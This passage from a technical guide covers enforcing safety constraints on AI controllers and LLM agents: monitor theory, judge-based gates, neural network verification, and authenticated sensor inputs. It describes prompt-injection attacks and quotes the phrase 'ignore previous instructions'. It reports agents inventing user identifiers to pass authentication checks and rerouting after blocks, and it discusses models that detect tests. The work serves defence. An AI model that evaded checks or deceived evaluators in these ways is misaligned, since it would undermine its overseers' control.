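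A monitor cannot enforce rules about what an observer can infer, for a different reason. Whether an email reveals a medical appointment depends on what the agent would have written without the appointment. If it would have sent the same words to move any meeting, the email reveals nothing. A monitor that observes a single run cannot make this comparison. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all email after the agent has read a private event, but that blocks many harmless messages as well as the leak. Schneider notes that enforcing any stricter policy also enforces the original one, and that the extreme case is a policy that permits nothing. The section "Limiting which tools a language-model agent can use" covers more precise rules of this kind for agents.

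Some monitors can do more than stop a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, judge a monitor by two standards. It is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already complied. They describe edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them once the series is valid. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

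This lets a monitor enforce some rules about what must eventually happen. For example, if a program that does anything must at some point record an audit, the monitor holds back all the program's actions until it performs the audit. More generally, Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any reasonable "renewal" property, meaning one where an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a valid state.

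Their proof assumes that the monitor can hold actions back, and Ligatti and colleagues use email to show where this assumption fails. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it, and then undo the sending, because the email has to leave the system before anyone can reply. Insulin also cannot be taken back once it is in the body. For these actions, the enforcement point has to decide before the action happens, using the information it has at that moment.

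### Computing the condition, or judging its meaning

A mechanism also needs a check that finishes. Basin and colleagues' definition of enforceability requires a program that halts with an answer for every action it may have to check. Comparing a dose with a limit, verifying a signature, and looking up an address on a list all meet this requirement easily.

No program can compute exactly whether a message contains private information, though a person or a language model can often judge this correctly. Checking such a condition with another language model doesn't remove the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and enforcement for agents, describes verification using language models as accessible and scalable but lacking formal soundness.

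The analyst can sometimes replace a condition on a message's meaning with a condition on its form. For example, the calendar agent could fill in a fixed template with the old time and the new time, and the mail server could refuse any other message. A program can check exactly whether a message fits the template. However, the agent can no longer write a helpful explanation, even a harmless one.

### Keeping the enforcement point out of reach

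In 1972, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every access a program makes. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* lists its three conditions: it gets control at every event the policy covers, it blocks events that would violate the policy, and nobody can subvert it. A rule in a language model's prompt against revealing private events meets none of these conditions. Because the model has to enforce the rule on itself, any text that changes its behaviour can also remove the protection.

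Getting control at every relevant event is hard. Schneider warns that the rule against sending after reading works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending, some of which may be hidden deep in the system. In the calendar agent, `update_event` could be one of these. If the calendar service notifies attendees whenever a calendar event changes, `update_event` can also send them text, and a filter on `send_email` will miss it.

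An adversary may also corrupt the monitor's inputs rather than the monitor itself. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors that enforce rules spanning several tool calls. Monitors with information about timing and the relations between events could apply finer rules, but those rules depended on content that an attacker could add to. For instance, a monitor that looks for the word "approved" in earlier messages would accept an approval from anyone who can send a message. The approval should arrive through a channel that only the approver can use.

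The model can cause the same problem without an attacker. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes cases where a model got past an authentication check by making up user identifiers, or found another unsafe route after a monitor blocked the direct one. The check should therefore take the user's identity from the login session rather than from the model's tool call, where the model can supply an identity that passes.

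### A theorem for agents that act through tools

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, brings these questions together for language-model agents by studying a gate, a program that allows, blocks or replaces each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. The gate can base its decision on the proposed action, the actions that have already taken effect, and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts from outside, which the theorem assumes are always correct. A gate effectively enforces a policy if it is sound and transparent, where transparent now means that it never blocks or changes any action in a compliant run.

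The theorem uses the following notation:

- *P* is the policy, written as the set of endless action sequences it permits.
- A bad prefix is a finite sequence that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
- Good(*P*) is the set of finite sequences that contain no bad prefix at their start.
- *T* is the set of tests the gate can apply to data, such as comparing an amount with a limit.
- Π is the set of outside facts.
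- RA[*T*; Π] is the class of policies whose good sequences a particular kind of simple machine can recognise. The machine has a finite number of states, some registers that store data, and counters, and it may use only the tests in *T* and the facts in Π.

For any policy *P* that permits at least one sequence, the theorem is:

*P* is effectively enforceable by a deterministic (*T*; Π)-gate ⟺ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[*T*; Π].

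A gate can enforce a policy if and only if every violation shows up in a finite history and the gate has enough memory, tests and outside facts to recognise the histories that do not yet contain a violation.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recognising machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take the machine into a bad state. For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden endless sequence whose every finite prefix could still be extended to a permitted run. A transparent gate must allow each next action in this sequence, so it lets the whole sequence through and is not sound. The proof also shows that the finite sequences a sound and transparent gate leaves unchanged are exactly the good ones, so the gate itself serves as the recognising machine.

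Ray illustrates the limit with the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't tell whether a confirmation will come. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run that would have been compliant. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the money has already been sent. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but only in a system where payments can wait. Replacing the payment with another action doesn't help, because that also changes a compliant run.

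The usual fix is to reverse the order, so that the agent may pay only after a confirmation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats this as the typical form of an agent's obligation, in which an irreversible action on something requires prior approval for that same thing. The new policy is a safety property, but it differs from the original and cannot work if the confirmation is a receipt that the payee issues after being paid.

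Ray applies the theorem to an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies:

| Policy | What the gate needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total transfers to any recipient in a day must not exceed a cap | One running total for each recipient and day, and a trusted clock | Exactly enforceable |
| After the user revokes access, the assistant must send nothing | One flag, which the revocation sets | Exactly enforceable |
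| The assistant must not email personal data to anyone off the approved list | The list, and a correct answer to "does this contain personal data?" | Depends on a fallible judge |

To enforce the cap, the gate adds the proposed amount to the running total and refuses the transfer if the sum is over the limit. The check doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the transfer or what input led it to do so. The insulin pump's dose cap works the same way.

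The gate can check half of the policy on personal data just as easily, by looking up the recipient's address. The theorem still holds for this policy if something supplies a correct answer for the other half every time, but nothing available does.

Ray also proves that no program can always tell whether a set of rules could ever block anything if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A developer may want to check this because a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. The gate could still run rules in this language without difficulty. If the counters only go up and the rules only compare them with fixed limits, as in caps and quotas, a program can always find the answer, which is a good reason to write constraints in a simple rule language.

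### When a judge supplies the answer

For conditions that depend on meaning, developers often use a judge, a model that gives each proposed action a risk score. The gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions.

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 instructions, 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals, from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. Ray measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives an AUC of .5, and perfect separation gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from .660 to .858, and larger models were not consistently better. The judges received only the instruction's text, without the surrounding conversation, and may do better with more context.

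Context matters for some questions. Ray presented each of 123 tool calls twice, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with the same instruction coming from untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance, because the call is identical in both versions. When also given the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised version as riskier 96.7 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so 56.1 per cent of the time.

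Ray then set each judge's threshold by a method that limits the share of violations the gate misses. Given *n* known violations and a target miss rate δ, the method ranks the violations' scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score ranked (*n* + 1)δ, rounded down. If that rank is zero, the gate must block everything, which happened with all 23 judges at a target of 5 per cent.

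That result reflects the small number of known violations more than the quality of the judges. A 5 per cent target allows anything through only if the number of known violations plus one, multiplied by 0.05, is at least 1. This requires at least 19 violations, but each threshold was set on half of the 35, which is at most 18. To hold the chance of any violation to 5 per cent over a task of 20 decisions, Ray's basic method divides the target by 20, which raises the minimum to 399 known violations. Another version of the method avoids the division but needs a collection of whole tasks that resemble the ones the agent will face.

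When the target was loosened to 10 per cent, one of the better judges missed about 1 per cent of violations but still blocked 78 per cent of harmless items. At a target of 20 per cent, it missed 13.8 per cent of violations, but there were so few examples that the true rate could have been as high as 26.4 per cent.

Ray also put gates into a running agent. When a small language model worked through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate, attackers succeeded in 45 of them. A gate that used a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced this to 4 by blocking 78 per cent of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from .254 to .180. In the office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without the gate, yet the gate blocked 85 per cent of calls and cut task success from .254 to .163. A lighter gate blocked 12 per cent of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction from 45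 that is too small to distinguish from chance across the whole set.

A gate that blocks most calls will stop most attacks even if its judge can barely tell attacks from legitimate calls, so the fall from 45 to 4 is weak evidence that the judge recognised attacks. After a blocked call, the agent also took a different route, which sometimes led to an attack. In a repeat with 389 matched pairs of episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. An analyst therefore has to run the agent with the gate in place to find out how the gate will perform, because recorded actions don't show how the agent would respond to a blocked call.

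Exact checks can avoid this drawback. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small Python programs to check an agent's tool arguments against the state of a database. These checks could raise the agent's task success by stopping wrong database changes that would have made a task impossible to complete.

### Small error rates over many decisions

A low error rate for one decision can become a high one for a system that runs all day. Suppose each decision has a probability *p* of violating a constraint, independently of the others. The chance that one decision is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one violation is therefore:

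1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance of at least one violation is 63 per cent. An insulin system that computed a dose for every five-minute reading would make 1,000 decisions in about three and a half days. Keeping the chance of a violation below 5 per cent over that period would require *p* to be about 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

A violation gets through only if the controller proposes it and the judge misses it, so *p* is the share of proposed actions that are violations multiplied by the judge's miss rate. If one proposed action in 50 is a violation and the judge misses 5 per cent of violations, *p* is 0.001.

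Ordinary errors are rarely independent. A failing glucose sensor may produce a run of bad readings, so violations cluster, and the chance of at least one is then lower than the formula gives. The analyst can still use *n* × *p* as an upper bound on that chance, because it holds whether or not the errors are independent.

An adversary undermines both calculations. An attacker who fails can change the wording and try again, so each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. An attacker who finds an input that works can reuse it, and is almost certain to succeed the second time. The value of *p* is also wrong, because it came from inputs that nobody had chosen to cause errors. Ray found that altering the text judges receive, without changing the action itself, made most of the judges miss more violations.

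In principle, the analyst can allow for this. Ray shows that if an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at each decision, a limit of δ on the chance of an unsafe episode becomes δ + *H*η, where *H* is the number of decisions. For 1,000 decisions, even an η of 0.001 makes the limit useless, because it adds 1 to a limit on a probability. The analyst would also have to show that no attack can raise the miss rate by more than η, which Ray lists as an open problem for reworded text.

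### Four grades of constraint

The test sorts constraints by what stands behind them. The analyst gives each constraint the highest of these grades that it can support:

- **Externally enforced:** all five answers are yes, so a mechanism outside the learned model guarantees the constraint under stated assumptions.
- **Proved:** no outside mechanism enforces the constraint, but a mathematical proof shows that the trained model obeys it for every input in a specified set. "Constraints on the neural network itself" covers how to obtain such proofs.
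- **Statistical:** the only support is a measured or bounded violation rate for a stated population of inputs.
- **Aspiration:** no mechanism, proof or bound supports the constraint against the assumed adversary.

A constraint's grade depends on both its wording and the adversary. A judge's miss rate may be enough to grade a constraint as statistical for a user's ordinary mistakes, but the same constraint remains an aspiration against someone who can choose the text. The table grades some constraints from the two running examples.

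| Constraint | What decides the grade | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The pump must refuse any dose that takes the total over a set period above the patient's limit | The pump records what it delivers and can refuse a command | Externally enforced, if nobody has altered the pump's software, clock or limit |
| For readings within a stated range, a small change in the latest reading must not change the dose by more than a stated amount | This concerns the model's own calculation, over a set of inputs that someone can specify | Proved, once someone has completed the proof for the model in use |
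| The calendar server must send attendees a notice within a minute of any change to a meeting | The server can send the notice itself | Externally enforced while the server is running, though not for the notice's arrival |
| The agent's emails must not reveal private events | This needs a judgement of meaning | Statistical in ordinary use, and an aspiration against an attacker who can influence the text |
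| The agent must ignore instructions planted in an invitation | Only the model separates instructions from information | Aspiration against an attacker who can choose the wording |

Enforcing a constraint externally guarantees only what the constraint states. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, runtime monitors currently offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety improvements, but their guarantees cover only one step or a short series of steps.

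Narrow constraints are easier to grade accurately than broad ones. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing and evaluation practices and found that these practices did not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They judged that maturing methods could still support narrower claims, including claims about constraints that software enforces while the system runs. An analyst should therefore split a broad constraint before grading it. For example, "The agent must not email private information to outsiders" becomes a check on the recipient's address, which the mail server can enforce, and a check on the content, which it can't. If the analyst grades them together, the whole constraint gets the lower grade, and the analyst may overlook a protection that would have been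 easy to build.

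## Constraints on the neural network itself

Analysts tend to start with constraints on the learned controller's model, such as "the network shall not issue command X in state Y" and "the network shall not be misled by manipulated input". Nothing outside the network enforces either constraint as written, so the best grade available is "proved". To reach that grade, the network must be one that a verification tool can handle, and it must be possible to describe the inputs and outputs in numbers.

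### Working a proof by hand

A verification tool needs an input region and an output condition. It searches the region for an input whose output breaks the condition, and it proves that none exists, returns a counterexample, or runs out of time without an answer. For the insulin system, "the dosing model must not command a large dose when glucose is low" could become "for every reading from 2 to 4 millimoles per litre, the dose must be at most 2.5 units". The second version refers to readings rather than actual glucose because the network receives only readings.

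Suppose an invented dosing network takes one reading, *x*, and has two neurons of a very common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

- *h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* − 5)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 3)
- dose = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The simplest method carries a lower and an upper bound through the network. When *x* is between 2 and 4, 2*x* − 5 is between −1 and 3, so *h*₁ is between 0 and 3. Similarly, *x* − 3 is between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ is between 0 and 1. These bounds allow a dose of at most 3 − 0 = 3 units.

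That is over the limit, so the attempt has proved nothing. It hasn't found a violation either. *h*₁ reaches 3 only at a reading of 4, while *h*₂ is 0 only at readings of 3 or less, and the bounds ignore the fact that both neurons receive the same reading. Splitting the region at 3 fixes this:

- For readings from 2 to 3, *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 1, so the dose is at most 1 unit.
- For readings from 3 to 4, neither neuron's input is negative, so the dose is (2*x* − 5) − (*x* − 3) = *x* − 2, which is at most 2 units.

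The dose never exceeds 2 units anywhere in the region, which proves that the constraint holds. If the limit were 1.5 units, the same analysis would have produced a reading of 4 as a counterexample.

Engineers call this method branch and bound. Any neuron whose input could be positive or negative may need a split, and each split can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good tools avoid most splits by computing tighter bounds than the ones above.

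Verifiers can't always avoid timeouts. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a set of test problems that helps show why. Its designer took random logic puzzles, each asking whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, and turned each one into a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. The network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a tool that determines whether the network can produce that output also solves the puzzle. A verifier that always finished in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and no such verifier is known. A tool may therefore settle thousands of properties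 and still time out on the one an analyst most needs to check.

### What the tools can prove about a network

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that extended a standard method for linear programming to ReLU neurons. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu is still a benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, where it is now one of the smaller ones:

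| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Image classification with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Collins RUL | Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

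The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel vary, which leaves few neurons whose activation state is uncertain, even though the network is huge. The transformers are much smaller, but their operations are harder to bound than ReLUs, so the benchmark uses transformers with only two or three layers.

In the main track of the 2025 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437. These totals don't estimate how likely a tool is to settle an analyst's own constraint, because the competition uses problems chosen to be instructive. The transformer benchmark, for example, excludes every image that a standard attack could break or a simple verifier could already handle.

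The benchmarks also contain properties worth copying. Collins Aerospace proposed the benchmark on aircraft parts, which includes a rule that the prediction must move in a consistent direction when an input does. An insulin analyst could similarly require that, with all other inputs equal, a lower glucose reading never produces a larger dose. This doesn't require defining a "large" dose, and it would catch some absurd behaviour that a dose limit would miss.

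A verification tool's answer is not quite a proof. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another because the two rounded numbers differently. They therefore scored the competition twice, the second time accepting counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth. Under the second scoring, the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. The winner had none either time. SobolBox's count rose from 55 to 437, but it samples inputs and reports a property as holding without a sound proof, so its "verified" is a statistical result.

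An analyst can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than the patient needs, say 2.4 units instead of 2.5. The record of the constraint should also identify the tool, the hardware and the exact file of weights, since retraining the network invalidates the proof. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that analysts would have much less need to trust the tool.

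### Proofs about the whole loop

A proof about a single decision does not cover the decision's effects on the process being controlled. Each insulin dose changes the patient's glucose, which changes the next reading, and a series of individually acceptable doses can still add up to an overdose. Closed-loop verification accounts for these effects by combining the network with equations for the process it controls. A verification tool then computes every state the system could reach from a given set of starting states.

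The networks in this field are much smaller. The 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, none with more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. CORA attempted 23 problems and proved 14, although one proof covers only a reduced set of starting states. It showed that the controller violates its specification in 7 more and left 2 open. Across the four tools, the outcomes were essentially the same as in 2025, and the main progress was in speed.

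The adaptive cruise control benchmark shows how narrow such a proof can be. A car travels at about 30 metres per second, some 80 to 100 metres behind a slightly faster car, which then brakes. CORA took about three seconds to prove that the network keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The proof doesn't cover a wet road, another car cutting in, or anything that happens after those five seconds.

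In another benchmark, a set of networks advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid a second aircraft, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with the advice. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved that the aircraft stay safely apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. If the pilot always chooses the worst one, they come too close. The networks are the same in both cases, so a verdict of "safe" would depend on an assumption about the pilot. STPA's control structure helps here because it already shows the pilot as a controller whose behaviour needs its own assumptions.

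Whether a controller meets its specification can also depend on the timing of its actions. The benchmarks have networks act at intervals, but one tool, immrax, can only handle networks that act continuously. It found that the controller for a simple pendulum breaks its specification, although the other three tools had proved that the controller complies when it acts at the intended intervals.

For the insulin system, a closed-loop proof would need equations for how the patient's body responds to insulin, food and exercise, with ranges for those responses wide enough to include bad days. The proof would hold only while the patient stayed within those ranges. I expect an analyst would get more from the single-decision proof, whose assumptions are easier to check, together with a cap on the total dose.

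### Small changes, patches and false readings

A verifier can prove one version of "shall not be misled by manipulated input", called local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given input. In the transformer benchmark, the attacker may change each colour value in an image by one step out of 255. In an indoor robot benchmark, the camera may move by 0.01 millimetres or turn by 0.00025 degrees.

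Randomized smoothing gives a similar guarantee for classifiers that are too large for these tools. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The guarantee needs three quantities:

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value.
- *p*₁ is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer.
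- *p*₂ is an upper bound on the probability of any other answer.

The most common answer then stays the same for every change to the input whose length is less than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The reasoning is simplest with two possible answers, where *p*₂ = 1 − *p*₁ and the radius *R* is σΦ⁻¹(*p*₁). Moving the input by a distance *d* moves every noisy copy by *d*. In the worst case, the two answers meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and the share of copies with the original answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/σ). That share stays above one half until *d* reaches *R*.

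With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01, the certified radius is 1.16. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, which usually run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 1/255 produces a change of length 1.52, which is outside the radius even though no person would notice it. A sticker 50 pixels square covers 5 per cent of the image. If it changes each value beneath it by 0.5, the change has length 43, which is 37 times the radius. An attacker with a printed patch has no reason to keep the change small, so a certificate that covers only small changes does not protect against the patch.

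The certificate also applies only to the majority answer, so the system has to run the network on the noisy copies of the input for every decision in service. The guarantee does not hold if an engineer deploys the plain network instead. Because the probabilities are estimated by sampling, a certificate may still be wrong, with a small probability that the engineer chooses in advance.

Robustness gives less protection against a false glucose reading, because the attacker in the d-Nav scenario can replace a reading of 3 with one of 12. The two-neuron network above would give 1 unit for the first reading and 10 for the second, and 10 may be the right dose for a patient whose glucose really is 12. A network that gave the same dose for both readings would resist the attack but be useless for treating diabetes. Protection therefore has to come from establishing the reading's source.

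### Training for the constraint

Engineers can also try to train the constraint into the network. In adversarial training, they alter the training inputs to cause errors and train the network to respond correctly to the altered versions. This can make errors rarer, but it doesn't prove that any particular error is impossible.

The training method can make a proof easier to obtain. One of the closed-loop benchmarks has two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. Engineers trained one conventionally and the other on whole sets of nearby states. The verification tool CORA proved both safe, taking 412 seconds for the conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the set-trained controller. An analyst who expects to need a proof should therefore say so before training.

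The usual way to constrain a controller that learns by trial and error is to change its reward. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) bases an STPA procedure on this method. Engineers train the controller on the whole task but test it one phase at a time, adding disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and slow motors. They turn the failures they find into either limits on where the controller may operate or changes to its training.

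Their example is a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest. After 20 million training steps, they tested how often it got past a single tree:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone's success rate was 90 per cent. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those in its training, meaning obstacles that do not vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. For wider use, they added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results of retraining to future work and state that the method cannot provide formal guarantees.

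The evidence is too weak to conclude that the drone was safe. It still failed one time in twenty at the proposed limit. In still air it succeeded in all 20 flights, but that result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent. During those flights, the drone also broke one of the analysis's own constraints, which required it to stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle. Flights that broke this constraint without hitting the tree still counted as successes, so an analyst should measure violations of the constraint itself.

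The new penalty may reduce such violations, but a controller that maximises its total reward may still fly close to a tree if doing so saves enough time. The wind limit is a better constraint because a launch pad with a wind gauge can enforce it without relying on the network, by keeping the drone from launching. In this case, this limit was the most useful result of testing the network.

### Language models and planted instructions

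For the calendar agent, the corresponding constraint is "the agent shall ignore instructions in retrieved text". A verification tool can't check this, because nobody can specify in numbers which texts contain an instruction or which actions count as obeying it. Even with a specification, model size would still be an obstacle, since the transformers in the competition's dedicated benchmark have under 80,000 parameters and large language models have billions.

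Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the website passes them to its database, which runs them. Engineers prevent SQL injection by sending the website's command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent defence. A model receives its developer's instructions and the text of an invitation as one sequence and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them.

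Developers can mark the outside text or train the model to give it less weight, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. Filters for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" are weaker, since an attacker can reword the attack endlessly. He expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk and advises against using a language model where the system can't tolerate that risk. His argument is based on how current models work. A different design might one day provide a boundary, but until then the constraint can be statistical at best.

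Developers measure how well models resist attacks. Anthropic, for example, included prompt-injection robustness in its safety tests of Claude Opus 5. But a violation rate applies only to the tasks and attacks tested. Testing Ray's ungated agent only on office work would have given a rate of zero, although attacks succeeded in its other tasks.

Models that detect tests add another difficulty. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document Anthropic published about the model's testing. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, investigators found good evidence in 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The share for Claude Opus 5 was 32 per cent. The audit covered behaviour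 in general, so the share in prompt-injection tests could be different.

If a test finds violations in 1 per cent of runs, and the model behaved perfectly in the 43 per cent of runs where awareness of the test influenced it, then the violation rate in the other 57 per cent is 1/0.57, or about 1.8 per cent. That correction would be tolerable, but if awareness had influenced 95 per cent of the runs, the rate in the rest would be 20 per cent. The size of the correction depends on how completely the investigators detect awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

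The error could also go the other way, if a model takes more risks when it treats the consequences as unreal. cheema complains that the system card contains no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Without that estimate, an analyst should record a violation rate from a system card as a rate under test conditions, and not use it in the calculation for repeated decisions as if it had been measured in service.

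### Rewriting three aspirations

An aspirational constraint usually reflects a real loss, so deleting it would be a mistake. The analyst can instead identify the action that would cause the loss, require a component outside the model to block it, and document what that component will still allow.

| Aspiration | Enforceable substitute | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| The dosing network shall not be misled by false readings | The dosing service must pass on only signed readings within the range that the network's proof covers, and the pump must refuse any dose above the patient's cap | If someone interferes with the sensor, the meter can sign a false but plausible reading, and a dose below the cap can still be too large |
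| The drone shall avoid obstacles in any weather | The launch pad must refuse take-off when its gauge shows wind above 4.5 metres per second | The wind can rise during the flight, and the drone failed in 5 per cent of simulated attempts at the limit itself |
| The agent shall ignore instructions in retrieved text | The mail server must refuse any message from the agent that does not fit a fixed template containing the old and new meeting times | A planted instruction can still make the agent move a meeting or send a false notice, and `update_event` may carry text to attendees |

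The range check in the insulin row makes the proof useful in operation. A proof covers only the inputs in its region, and a simple comparison in the dosing service can keep all other inputs from reaching the network. The service can treat an out-of-range reading as missing, which triggers the backup dosing plan.

The entries in the last column need an owner to decide, for example, whether the user's employer can accept the risk that a stranger's invitation moves a board meeting. If not, the calendar server could require the user's approval for every change, and the analyst would write that as a new constraint.

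## Checking where inputs come from and sensing without learned components

An adversary who can supply false readings doesn't need to attack the learned model. Two kinds of constraint address this. A provenance constraint requires a component to check where each reading came from and whether anyone has changed it, which stops an attacker on the network. An independent-sensing constraint requires another measurement of the same quantity by a separate route, in case the attacker can deceive the sensor.

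### Device identity and message authentication

Checking where an input came from starts with identifying the device that sent it. For the insulin system, the manufacturer should give each glucose meter its own private key, held in a chip that can use the key without revealing it. The dosing service holds the matching public key. If every meter of one model shared a key, an attacker could buy a meter, extract the key and sign readings for every patient.

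The service also has to link each key to the right patient. An attacker who registers their own meter to a patient's account does not need to forge signatures, because that meter's signatures are valid. Registration therefore needs its own constraint, for example that the service must refuse a new meter until the patient confirms it on a device already registered. Mitra and colleagues reviewed 140 records of medical device vulnerabilities and found that poor credential handling and weak authentication were among the most common.

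To authenticate a message, the meter signs it with its private key. The service checks the message and signature using the public key, and the check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. A message authentication code takes less computation, but the same secret key both makes and checks the code, so an intruder in the dosing service could use that key to forge readings from the meter.

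The signed message must contain everything that affects the dose, including the meter's identity, the value, the unit, the time and a sequence number. The unit is easy to forget, but an attacker who could change only the unit could make a reading about 18 times too high, because one millimole per litre of glucose is about 18 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

The signature must also come from the meter. In d-Nav, a reading can travel from the meter to the meter's cloud server and then to the model. If that server reformats the reading and signs the result, the signature protects the reading only after it leaves the server, and an intruder in the server can change readings before signing them. The server should forward the meter's original signed message so that the dosing service can check it.

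### Freshness

A recorded message keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could record a high reading after lunch and replay it at night, when the patient's glucose is low. The sequence number in each signed message stops such replays, but an attacker can still delay a message and deliver it before the service receives a newer one. Only the age limit restricts this attack. If glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute, a ten-minute-old reading is 30 mg/dL too high, so the engineer has to choose a limit short enough that a dose based on the oldest accepted reading would still be safe.

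Checking a reading's age requires the meter's clock and the service's clock to agree. If an attacker sets the meter's clock an hour ahead, a reading held back for an hour will look new. If the link works in both directions, the service can instead send a random number with each request, and the meter can take a new reading and sign it together with that number. The service then measures the delay with its own clock.

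A controller that combines several sensors also needs their readings to describe the same moment. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that disturb the synchronisation between a vehicle's sensor streams. If the vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second, a camera image taken a tenth of a second before the laser scan is 3 metres out of place. The constraint should limit the age difference between readings as well as the age of each one.

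### When a check fails

A failed check can have an innocent cause, so the response depends on which check failed and how often.

| What the service finds | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One invalid signature | A damaged message or an attempted forgery | Discard the reading and request another |
| Repeated invalid signatures | An attack or a faulty meter | Start the backup dosing plan and alert the patient and the manufacturer |
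| A valid signature with an old sequence number | A replay or a duplicate from the app | Discard the reading and record the event |
| A valid signature on a reading that is too old | Network trouble or deliberate delay | Treat the reading as missing |
| A valid signature from an unregistered meter | A replacement meter or an attacker's meter | Refuse its readings until the patient confirms the meter |

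The service must not fall back on unsigned readings when signed ones stop arriving. Otherwise, an attacker could turn off the protection by jamming the signed messages. The app should also not display a rejected reading as if it were normal, because a patient who injects by hand may use it to choose a dose.

### Replacing the signature scheme

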